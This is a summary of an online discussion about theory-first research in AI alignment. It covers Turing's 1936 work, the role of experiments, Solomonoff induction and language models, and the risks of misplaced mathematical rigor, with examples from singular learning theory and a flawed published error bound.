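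Altair's model is the theory of computation. In Altair's account, Alan Turing worked it out in 1936, apparently without experiments, to build better computers. One commenter questioned this history. As the commenter remembered Turing's biography, Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and his formalism only later proved convenient for other purposes. Altair wasn't confident either way. If the commenter is right, Turing's work shows that pure mathematics can turn out to be useful, but it doesn't show that aiming it at a practical problem works. Altair's main critic in the comments added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat formal theory.

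Another commenter defended the approach by citing Einstein's thought experiments, Turing machines and Leo Szilard's work on Maxwell's demon, and noted that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that these ideas are valued because scientists went on to test them, and that experiments are meant to rule out wrong ideas. Ngo also joined the discussion and reported having moved close to the realism about rationality that the 2018 post had questioned.

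Altair replied that the word "experiments" wasn't meant to cover all contact with reality. Altair worried constantly about whether assumptions matched the world, and intended to look for concrete applications once a theory made strong claims. After more than three years of work, no such theory existed yet.

Based on Solomonoff's theory, one commenter had expected language models to be fairly good, without further training, at predicting the kind of data the theory assumes, and apparently they were. The commenter called this evidence very loose, but it shows that an idealized theory can suggest experiments on current models even if no theorem connects the two.

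The critic's most general objection was that mathematics gives an appearance of certainty and rigor that is unjustified until someone shows that the model suits the problem. A proof makes it certain that the conclusion follows from the conditions, and readers can easily extend that confidence to the conditions themselves.

This risk is greater for some kinds of theorem than for others. If an exact theorem's conclusion fails in a real system, its defenders can always answer that the conditions didn't quite hold. A limit theorem is compatible with any behavior over a finite time. If a theorem has an error term ε, researchers can measure ε in a real system and check whether it is small enough for the theorem to be useful. For natural latents, they can measure the mediation and redundancy errors in any data set small enough for them to estimate the probabilities.

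People can also assume an error term that nobody has established. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that this happens with singular learning theory, which studies learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. According to the post, researchers find interesting quantities in trained networks and wrongly assume that the theory explains them fully or "up to a controllable error". The post compares the theory to the harmonic oscillator, the physicist's model of a weight on a spring. Under some assumptions, every physical system behaves like an oscillator in a limit, but the limit doesn't always apply.

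Even an error bound with a published proof can be wrong, as Wentworth and Lorell's bound of 9ε for resampling was.
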